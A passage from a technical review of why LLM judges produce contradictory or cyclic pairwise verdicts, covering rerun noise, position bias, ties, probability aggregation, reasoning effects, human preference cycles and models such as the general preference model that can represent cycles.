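With the same instructions, Qwen3-32B picked the best answer in 85.7% of the comparisons with a known winner. If its failures in the remaining 14.3% were all independent flips, and it flipped its verdicts equally often in comparisons without a known winner, the conflict rate would be about 34%, five times the measured rate.

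The two figures don't cover the same verdicts. Accuracy covers only the three pairs that include the best answer, and the judge may behave differently on the three pairs that compare two rejected answers. But even if the judge never flipped a verdict between two rejected answers, independent flips on 14.3% of the pairs that include the best answer would produce cycles on 24.5% of prompts. Errors among the rejected answers could raise that figure but not lower it.

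Ties are a more serious complication because they count as failures in the accuracy figure but can't help form a cycle. The judge's instructions reserved ties for answers of equivalent quality, which should have kept them fairly rare, but some of the 14.3% are probably ties.

The rest of the gap must come from errors that don't behave like independent flips. Some will be systematic, like a consistent preference for longer answers, and others will be flips between answers next to each other in the ranking. Either way, a method that looks for cycles will miss most of the judge's mistakes.

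### What happens when the judge sees the same question again

The direct way to measure random error is to repeat the same comparisons. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did this on a large scale in October 2026, using 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard. In every run, each prompt came with the same two answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared them on a five-step scale, once in each order. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win for one model or a tie. Yorke also fixed the judge's version and set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero.

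Yorke ran this set-up three times on the same day. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs. Only 2.0% switched from a win for one model to a win for the other, and the remaining changes were into or out of a tie.

GPT-4.1 mini's overall score barely changed across the three runs, at 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 105 prompts whose results changed between the first two runs, 56 moved in its favour and 49 against it, so most of the changes cancelled out. A shift of one point can still matter when many models have similar scores. The three runs would have ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models under Arena-Hard's own scoring method.

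The 21.2% rate is probably higher than typical. Yorke deliberately chose two almost evenly matched models, and the study's scoring rule counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Counting those cases as ties lowers the rate to 19.3%.

The judge's instructions made a much larger difference. When GPT-4.1 reasoned in writing before its verdict, 17.7 to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, depending on the other instructions. When it returned only a verdict, 2.0 to 7.0% changed, and at most 0.4% switched from one winner to the other. Written reasoning adds more randomness, since one different word early on can lead the judge to a different conclusion. But the verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

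Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, found a similar pattern on another task, in which judges decided whether a single answer met each requirement on a list. They repeated every question five times at a temperature of 1, which allows much more randomness. With reasoning on, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 7.4% of requirements, up from 1.6% without it. The rate also rose for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but stayed at about 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

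The Alibaba instructions told the judge to give its verdict without reasoning, so Yorke's verdict-only figures on Arena-Hard are the closer comparison for the conflict rate. They are consistent with single verdicts flipping 1 or 2% of the time, near the 2.3% that the noise model requires, because a reversal in one of the two orders can show up as a move into or out of a tie. But GPT-4.1 is a different judge from Qwen3-32B, and only rerunning Qwen3-32B on the same groups of four could show how many of its cycles are random.

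Even at a temperature of zero, judges do not always give the same output for the same input. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suspects that the cause is the way servers process requests. A server handles many requests at once, and the mix can affect the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. This changes the rounding very slightly, which can be enough to change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens.

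### The noise is uneven

Ayyagari's data can be used to check whether every verdict is equally likely to flip. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 comparisons from an earlier version of Arena-Hard ten times each, and two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9% of them. If every verdict were equally likely to flip, each would have about a 2.5% chance of flipping. About 23% of the comparisons would then have at least one flipped verdict in ten runs, and nearly nine in ten of those would have only one.

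In reality, the judge's verdict is close to a coin toss on some comparisons and almost perfectly steady on the rest, which is a very different pattern. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons. Of the other 12.5%, only about a quarter had a single dissenting verdict, and half had a split of seven to three or closer.

The error rate implied by a conflict rate depends on how errors are spread across pairs. Suppose that a judge comparing four answers flips only verdicts between neighbours in its ranking, each independently with probability s. A single flip never makes a cycle. A cycle requires the judge to flip its verdict on the middle two answers and on at least one of the other neighbouring pairs, which happens with probability s²(2 − s). A conflict rate of 6.7% then implies that s is about 19%. The same conflict rate fits a judge that flips every verdict with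 probability 2.3% and a judge that flips almost a fifth of its verdicts on the difficult neighbouring pairs and none of the others.

The second judge would also explain more of the mistakes. The best answer has only one neighbour, so flips would affect about 6% of the comparisons that count towards accuracy. That is still less than half of Qwen3-32B's 14.3%.

### Whether there is one ranking underneath

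The noise view also assumes that random errors scatter around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested a version of this assumption on seven open models. The models repeatedly chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the longer-lived of two isotopes, or the person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

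One study looked at how often a model chose each option. Suppose it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If each item has one underlying score and the noise is the same for all items, the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other two. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. Liu and colleagues' flip model also implies it, because every verdict in that model has the same chance of being right.

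Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets in which one ranking plus noise produced every choice. The real shortfalls were larger, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither position bias nor a mixture of prompts explains the difference. The excess ranged from an average of 0.02 percentage points for one model comparing cities to about 9 points for another on the moral dilemmas.

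The result is evidence against uniform noise around one ranking, but not against every kind of noise. In the example above, a model that picks A over C only 75% of the time fails the test, yet it still picks A over B, B over C and A over C more often than not. Its choices fit one ranking, with more noise on some pairs than on others, as in Ayyagari's data. The tasks also differ from judging answers to a prompt, although choosing the funnier joke is fairly similar.

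*Can LLMs Rank?*, a study of triage decisions, gives another reason not to treat cycles as a direct measure of noise. It points out that a judge that picked a random ranking on every run and followed it perfectly would never produce a cycle, even though its rankings would have nothing in common. Another judge could produce the same cycles every time. When the researchers had three models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, a Llama model had the fewest cyclic triples, but a Qwen model's rankings agreed best from run to run. Some of the variation between runs may come from which pairs the program happened to compare rather than from the judge.

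### What averaging over reruns can remove

If the noise model is right, asking the judge about each pair three times and keeping the majority verdict should remove most cycles. The flip probability would fall from 2.3% to about 0.16%, because at least two of the three verdicts would have to flip. In groups of four, the conflict rate would fall from 6.7% to about 0.5%. If it stayed at 5 or 6%, random flips could not be the main cause. Yorke lists majority verdicts over repeated runs as something still to be tested.

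Taking the majority of three verdicts triples the number of comparisons, from 28 to 84 for a group of eight answers. It also helps least where the judge is least steady. If the judge picks A over B 60% of the time, a single verdict goes against its usual preference 40% of the time, a majority of three does so 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven still does so 25% of the time. Recording the split, or a tie, may be more useful than forcing a winner.

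Averaging repeated runs does not remove systematic errors, including position bias if the order is fixed, or stable disagreements between judges. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above the open model Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. This could be self-preference, or the judges may have treated answers that were cut off at the length limit differently. Running the same judge more times would not show which explanation is correct.

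Rerunning the judge also doesn't make up for a small set of prompts. Ayyagari ranked ten models by their Arena-Hard scores. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate, and there were still six after averaging out the differences between runs. The choice of prompts mattered more than the judge's randomness, so a developer with a fixed budget would often learn more from new prompts than from repeated ones.

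Rerunning comparisons can make a cycle more likely. Suppose a judge picks one of three standards at random for each comparison, and the standards rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. With one verdict per pair, it produces a cycle a third of the time. If it takes the majority verdict over enough reruns of each pair, it produces one almost every time.

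## The view that contradictions come from close calls and answer order

On this view, most contradictions arise when two answers are nearly equal in quality and something trivial, often which answer comes first, decides the verdict. The contradiction rate then depends on the answers and how the developer poses the question, as well as the judge.

Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a verdict is less likely to flip when the gap in quality is larger. A flip changes the log-likelihood of the result by the size of that gap. If a judge prefers A to B 52% of the time, the change is only ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08, so a flip is little evidence about the judge. If it prefers A 95% of the time, the change is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and a flip is probably a real mistake.

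Under the same model, cycles quickly become rarer as the answers differ more in quality. If three answers are equally good and each verdict is random, a quarter of the results are cycles. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84.5% of the time. The chance of a cycle in either direction is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, or about 15%. If each answer beats the next 90% of the time, the chance is only 2%.

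### Similar models and the violation rate

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this pattern in AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers from 20 models, ranging from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced both judges.

The researchers gave the judge two answers, labelled m and M, and asked it to name the better one. They recorded the probability it gave to each label to get a preference between 0 and 1. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the four results. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie, and contradictions involving ties counted as violations, as they do in the Non-Transitivity Ratio.

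They then picked four sets of three models by their AlpacaEval win rates. In the most spread-out set, GPT-4o had a win rate of 51.3%, Qwen1.5-72B 26.5% and Mistral-7B 14.7%. In the closest set, the rates were 26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%. The table shows the share of prompts with a violation, and the share that still have one without the tie band. Almost all of the remaining violations are true cycles.

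| Gap between first and second model, then second and third | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wide | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Wide, narrow | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Narrow, wide | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Narrow, narrow | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations doubled between the first set and the last, and the number of prompts with cycles rose from 2 to 23 out of 805. Four sets of models is a small sample, but the researchers also plotted all 6,840 ordered triples of the 20 models, and violations again peaked where both gaps were close to zero.

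GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates barely changed. They were close to 25%, whereas a judge that chose at random between a win, a loss and a tie would violate transitivity in 14 of the 27 possible outcomes, or 52%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate for cycles alone stayed below 2%, far below the 25% expected from a judge that chose at random between a win and a loss.

This low figure doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo was a good judge, because a judge that can hardly tell answers apart can also produce very few cycles. Xu and colleagues found that its verdicts depended mostly on answer order. Averaging the two orders left its preferences close to 0.5, and the researchers suspect that other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, then decided the comparisons consistently.

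### Deviations that don't form a cycle

Xu and colleagues also used a graded measure, Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation, which scores how inconsistent three preferences are, based on the strength of each.

It builds on the Bradley–Terry formula, where γ is an answer's strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ_A − γ_B))

The odds of A beating B, P/(1 − P), are then e^(γ_A − γ_B). The logarithm of the odds, s_AB, is therefore the gap in strength between A and B. The gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

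Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7. Each preference has odds of 7 to 3, so the odds that it prefers A to C should be 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. If the observed probability is only 0.6, the judge still ranks A above B and B above C, with no cycle, but its preference for A over C is much weaker than the other two imply.

Any two of the preferences predict the third in the same way. For A and B, the prediction is:

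expected P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_AC − s_BC))

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would turn a perfectly consistent 0.7 into 0.3. The error is probably only in the text, because Xu and colleagues report a deviation of 0.0004 for win rates between whole models, and the misprinted formula would have given a far larger number.

The deviation is the average, over the three pairs, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed preference and the expected one. This divergence is 0 when the two are equal and grows the more they differ. With natural logarithms, the example of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 has a deviation of about 0.045. A true cycle of three 0.51 preferences has a deviation about a hundredth as large.

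GPT-4-Turbo's average deviation rose from 0.112 in the most spread-out set of models to 0.143 in the closest. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was about 0.26 in all four sets, so the graded measure shows a problem that the count of cycles misses. However, the measure also depends on how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the judge's preferences. A judge that picked the better answer 90% of the time, however large the gap, would have a single ranking but still score above zero, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts a stronger preference across the widest gap.

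### How answer order produces contradictions

A judge might give answers A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 1, and add 1.5 points to whichever answer comes first. When it compares A with B, or B with C, the first answer wins because the bonus is larger than the 1-point gap. A beats C in either order because the gap between them is 2 points.

If a developer asks about each pair once, in random order, B beats A half the time and C beats B half the time. Both happen in a quarter of cases, and since A always beats C, each of those cases is a cycle. If the developer asks about each pair in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts differ, cycles never occur. But A then always ties with B, B always ties with C, and A always beats C, which the Non-Transitivity Ratio counts as a violation. The same judge's contradiction rate is therefore 25%, 0% or 100%, depending on the procedure and on whether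 the developer counts cycles or violations.

Xu and colleagues measured how often answer order changed the judge's preference. In the closest set of models, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders in about 60% of comparisons, and did so for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 prompts. There was one violation among those 217 prompts and 67 among the other 588, including 22 cycles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, order affected at least one comparison on over 96% of prompts.

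The researchers conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, since a few cycles remained where order made no difference. They suggest that the judge's criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are similar, but one cycle in 217 prompts is weak evidence for that. The effect of order is also hard to separate from the effect of similar quality, because order mostly changes the verdict when two answers are close.

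They then compared averaging both orders with picking one at random. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44%, with the smallest reduction in the closest set of models. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because two opposite verdicts average to a tie, and ties can also create violations.

Researchers were counting order effects well before anyone measured cycles in training data. In 2023, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* used "conflict rate" to mean the share of comparisons in which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The Alibaba team's conflict rate is a different measure, which needs at least three answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite flip rates of 25 to 50% from the 2023 paper and a later one.

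Their own tests of 21 judges show large differences between newer models. They measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts with human verdicts. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a small gap could still flip often, because favouring the first answer on some prompts and the second on others can cancel out.

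Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a strong position bias but gave nearly identical verdicts on reruns.

Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest gap of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) showed it pairs of summaries from the SummEval data set in both orders, it chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one pair.

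The wording of the question can also matter. In one experiment in *mimeo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra Pro gave the same verdict after an order swap on 72% of pairs when asked about the quality of advice, but on only 54% when asked how closely the advice matched an expert's views. Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, with 54% for quality and 58% for the match with the expert. The judges could declare ties, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

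### Consequences for benchmark rankings

To measure how far AlpacaEval's ranking depends on its baseline, Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same place in a given pair of rankings.

Cycles between whole models, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, did not cause this. The researchers found none among the 20 models when they used both answer orders and repeated calls. They did find smaller mismatches. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. When the researchers used one call per pair in random order, one cycle appeared, among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus.

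Some of the reshuffling is probably sampling error. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 percentage points, and several of the models had win rates that differed by less than that. These models could swap places even if the judge were transitive.

The researchers' solution is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. After a correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, so 177 of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as in Chatbot Arena, up from 173. The gain is modest, and part of it may come from the extra data, since the tournament uses ten times as many comparisons as a fixed baseline.

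Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that saves computation by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, in something like a binary search. Adding a model to a table of 20 then takes about 5 match-ups instead of 20, and agreement with human votes stays almost the same.

### Keeping the judge's probabilities

Averaging whole verdicts loses information about how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Wang and colleagues built TrustJudge around this idea. They attribute contradictions to coarse score scales and to ties, which could mean several different things.

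In one example, a judge scoring an answer out of five gives 62% probability to a 3 and 38% to a 4. The usual method records a 3, just as it would if the judge were certain. TrustJudge records the probability-weighted average, about 3.4. It also has the judge score on a 100-point scale and converts the result back to five points. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts between scores and direct comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. With GPT-4o, they fell from 28.0% to 22.6%.

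For comparisons, TrustJudge adds the probabilities of each outcome (A wins, B wins or a tie) over the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. If the judge with the 1.5-point bonus follows the Bradley–Terry model, it prefers A to B with probability 0.92 when A comes first and 0.38 when B does. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts differ, but TrustJudge picks A, whose average probability of winning is 0.65. B beats C by the same margin, and A beats C with an average of 0.80, which restores the ranking. This works for a bonus of any size, as long as the bonus is the same whichever answer comes first.

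A second version keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. The next table shows the share of sets of four answers with at least one violation under each method:

| Judge | Tie if the orders disagree | Probabilities added | Lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
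| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.0% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 6.6% |

Part of this drop is automatic, because a method that produces fewer ties also produces fewer violations that depend on them. According to Brocai and Becker, ties caused 85 to 90% of the violations that Wang and colleagues documented. But breaking ties at random would have created cycles in their place, as it does for the judge with the bonus. The low totals therefore suggest that the probabilities contain information about which answer the judge prefers.

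Wang and colleagues also report that agreement with the correct verdicts rose by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems because their score counts every tie as an error, so replacing ties with guesses would also have raised it.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025; a different Wang) provides a better test because it gives half a point for a tie, so guessing gains nothing on average. When Llama-3.1-8B could declare ties, combining its probabilities before choosing a verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, from 56.7% to 73.1%. Most of the apparent indecision was a usable preference that position bias had hidden.

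The same change also reduced transitivity violations. On MT-Bench, when the judges gave no written reasoning, the share of triples with a violation fell from 21.8% to 2.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.2% to 0.3% for GPT-4o.

These methods only work with judges whose token probabilities are available. They can also force a winner where a tie would be more accurate, so TrustJudge lets developers set a margin below which the result stays a tie.

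Judges seem to contradict themselves more often when the question is narrower. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues asked judges separately about factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Llama-3.1-70B had violations in 44.7% of sets of four on average, compared with 7.2% when it judged overall quality in the main test. The two tests used different prompts and answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But two answers are often equally coherent or factual even when one is clearly better overall, so narrower questions would produce more close calls. Adding the probabilities reduced the 44.7% rate to 16.2%.

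### Why written reasoning can increase contradictions

Like Liu, Guo and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that written reasoning made a judge less transitive. They tested GPT-4-Turbo on their closest set of models. They also tried giving the judge a checklist of things a good answer to the prompt should do. The figures are numbers of prompts, out of 805:

| Instructions | Order never changed the preferred answer | Violations, with ties | Cycles only |
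|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |

Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but more than doubled its violations. The checklist had little effect, and Feng and colleagues also found that fixed criteria had limited benefit. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may clash with the checklist.

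Wang, Zhang and Choi's results suggest another explanation. They found that reasoning makes a judge's probabilities much more extreme, because once the judge has argued for one answer, it is almost certain to choose it. When GPT-4o compared pairs from RewardBench, the average spread of its probabilities fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it.

When the two orders disagree, a judge without reasoning might prefer A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, which averages to 0.65 and makes A the clear winner. With reasoning, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01, which average to 0.5. The result is a tie or a win by a tiny margin, and both can lead to contradictions.

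Their measurements fit this account. The average difference between GPT-4o's preferences in the two orders was almost the same with and without reasoning (0.086 and 0.087), but the average squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. With reasoning, the preferences in the two orders disagreed less often, but when they did, they disagreed almost completely. This could explain why Xu and colleagues found both less sensitivity to order and more violations, although neither team tested the explanation directly.

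The effect on transitivity was much smaller in the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi. With the usual rule for ties, reasoning raised the share of triples with a violation from 2.2% to 2.6% for GPT-4o and from 21.8% to 23.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they combined the probabilities first, the rates were lower but the relative increases were larger, from 0.3% to 0.7% for GPT-4o and from 2.3% to 4.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

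### A test on newer judges

Brocai and Becker tested six small judges in 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. They used texts that people had already rated, so they knew the gap in quality between any two. One set was 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other was 200 graded student essays. They showed the judges each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

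Answer order changed verdicts much more often when the two texts were close in quality. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of the reading passage pairs and on 96% of the quarter with the widest gaps. For Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent judge, the figures were 9% and 46%. It gave different verdicts on more than half of even the pairs with the widest gaps, so close quality can't explain all of its inconsistency.

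None of the six judges had a measurable rate of true cycles on either set of texts. The procedure counts a cycle only if the judge picks the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, so a judge that flips on close pairs will rarely produce one. In most of the violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This pattern appeared in 3.6 to 29.3% of triples. Brocai and Becker argue that it can be a sensible result, since two gaps that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

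The violation rate and the rate of order flips had a correlation of 0.93 across the 12 combinations of judge and text set. Much of that correlation comes from Gemma-3-4B, which was far above the other judges on both measures. Without it, the correlation across the remaining ten combinations is about 0.66. The method also creates some of the link, because it turns every flip into a tie.

People wrote the texts, which varied widely in quality, so the same judges could contradict themselves more often when comparing a group of answers from a single model in training.

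## The view that some contradictions reflect real preferences

A judge can produce a cycle without making a mistake in any comparison. Suppose it rates three answers from 1 to 3 on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever of two answers is better on more of these criteria:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

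B beats A because it is clearer and shorter. A beats C because it is more accurate and clearer. C beats B because it is more accurate and shorter. The judge can rate all three responses correctly on accuracy, clarity and length and still produce this cycle by always preferring the response that is better on two of the three.

Combining the preferences of several people can also produce a cycle, just as combining several criteria can. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of three people who each have a consistent ranking but whose majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, which dates from 1785. In such a case, a judge that correctly predicted what most people prefer would also produce a cycle.

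A cycle can also come from uncertainty about how good each answer is. Suppose a judge scores answers separately on a nine-point scale and assigns equal probability to scores of 2, 4 and 9 for answer A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. Of the nine possible score pairs in each comparison, A outscores B in five, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five.

One of the rules that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested compares answers this way, by the chance that one outscores the other. Another compares average scores, which can't produce a cycle. In this example all three averages are 5, so they tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two rules were almost equally accurate on RewardBench (87.8% and 88.0%), so a rule that allows cycles isn't necessarily less accurate at comparing pairs.

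### The dispute over human choices

Economists and psychologists debated cyclic preferences long before AI judges existed. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory can't describe many people's economic preferences even approximately. The theory gives each option a single value, which rules out cycles.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) shows how a sensible rule can produce contradictory preferences. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two candidates' scores differ by 3 points or less, the employer picks the more experienced one, and otherwise picks the one with the higher score. Three candidates score 120, 123 and 126, and have six, four and two years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, and the second beats the third the same way.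 But the third beats the first, because their scores differ by 6 points. A developer who tells an LLM judge to prefer the more accurate answer, or the clearer one if they are about equally accurate, gives it the same kind of rule.

Tversky tested this with five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. From a group of 18 Harvard students, he picked eight whose choices in a first session suggested that they used such a rule. Each compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky predicted.

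Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, deny that such data show cyclic preferences. In their example, an academic adviser teaches in three different buildings and always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. Over time, the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. But on any given day, the adviser ranks the three places consistently, by their distance from the classroom.

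They therefore test whether a changing ranking could explain a person's choices. If it can, the choices must satisfy this condition for any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of rankings can explain these choices, although they look more orderly, because they give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

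Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, including May's. Twelve broke the limit, but only four of those violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis of Tversky's gambling experiment, which found that only one student's violation was significant under the correct statistical test.

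This undermines the older evidence for cycles, but it doesn't show that people have none. Pooled data can hide a few people with cyclic preferences. Even for one person, the test can miss a cycle. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but chose wrongly a third of the time, would produce the same percentages as the adviser.

Other experiments support the view that some cycles are real. Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, designed a study to rule out several competing explanations and still found systematic violations. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who used options that each beat the next more than half the time, like the uncertain scores above. They concluded that the cycles in people's choices reflected real preferences rather than noise.

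### Using repeated answers to find stable cycles

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because the analysis didn't let each participant have a different true order. Birnbaum's true-and-error model allows this. It assumes that a person has a true preference on each pair but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. The true preferences may or may not fit a ranking. The researcher asks every question at least twice.

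If a person errs on a pair with probability e, their two answers to it disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option they truly prefer. Disagreement on 18% of repeats therefore implies an error rate of 10%. The researcher can use this rate to calculate how often a person with a true ranking would produce a cycle by accident, and how often they would produce the same cycle twice.

For example, suppose a judge with a 10% error rate compares 1,000 groups of three answers. It has a true ranking for 950 of them and a true cycle for 50. The expected results are:

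| Judge's true preferences | Groups with a cycle on one run | Groups with the same cycle on two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking (950 groups) | 86 | 6 |
| Cycle (50 groups) | 37 | 27 |

After one run, most observed cycles are due to chance. About four in five of those that appear twice in the same direction reflect real preferences.

The calculation assumes that errors on separate runs are independent. This is doubtful for an AI judge at a temperature of zero, because a rerun may be almost identical to the first run. It is also doubtful for a judge with a strong position bias if the answers stay in the same order. The repeats therefore need some randomness and must present the answers in both orders.

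Stable cycles of the kind Tversky described seem to be uncommon in people. Birnbaum (2010) tested a family of rules that includes the employer's and found that few people made choices compatible with any of them.

### Models that can represent a cycle

If some cycles are real, a developer may want to keep them. The Bradley–Terry model can't do this, because it gives each answer a single strength. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and the strength of the preference for A over B is:

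s(A over B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns s into a probability. If y is 1 for every answer, s is x_A − x_B, as in Bradley–Terry. But if y can vary, the model can represent a cycle. Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), three evenly spaced points on a circle. Then s is 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, and the model gives each preference a probability of about 70%.

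With enough numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, provided that swapping the two answers exactly reverses the preference. It therefore has no position bias of its own. It processes each answer only once, whereas a model that reads two answers together must process every pair.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own model and a Bradley–Terry model on four sets of cyclic preferences. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50 to 62.9%. The Bradley–Terry model was bound to do badly because it ranks the responses, and no ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle.

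However, the researchers made these cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The test shows that the model can learn a cycle, but not that people or judges have cyclic preferences when the criterion stays the same.

The general preference model also scored higher on RewardBench, with 82.3% against 74.9% when both models used a small Gemma base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% when both used Llama-3.1-8B. RewardBench tests one pair of answers per prompt, so these gains don't show that representing cycles helps.

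Training on the general preference model's preferences gave mixed results. In one comparison, a policy trained with that model had a 48.3% win rate on AlpacaEval, and one trained with Bradley–Terry had 44.2%. But the first policy also wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, its win rate was 37.7%, compared with 42.2% for the Bradley–Terry policy.

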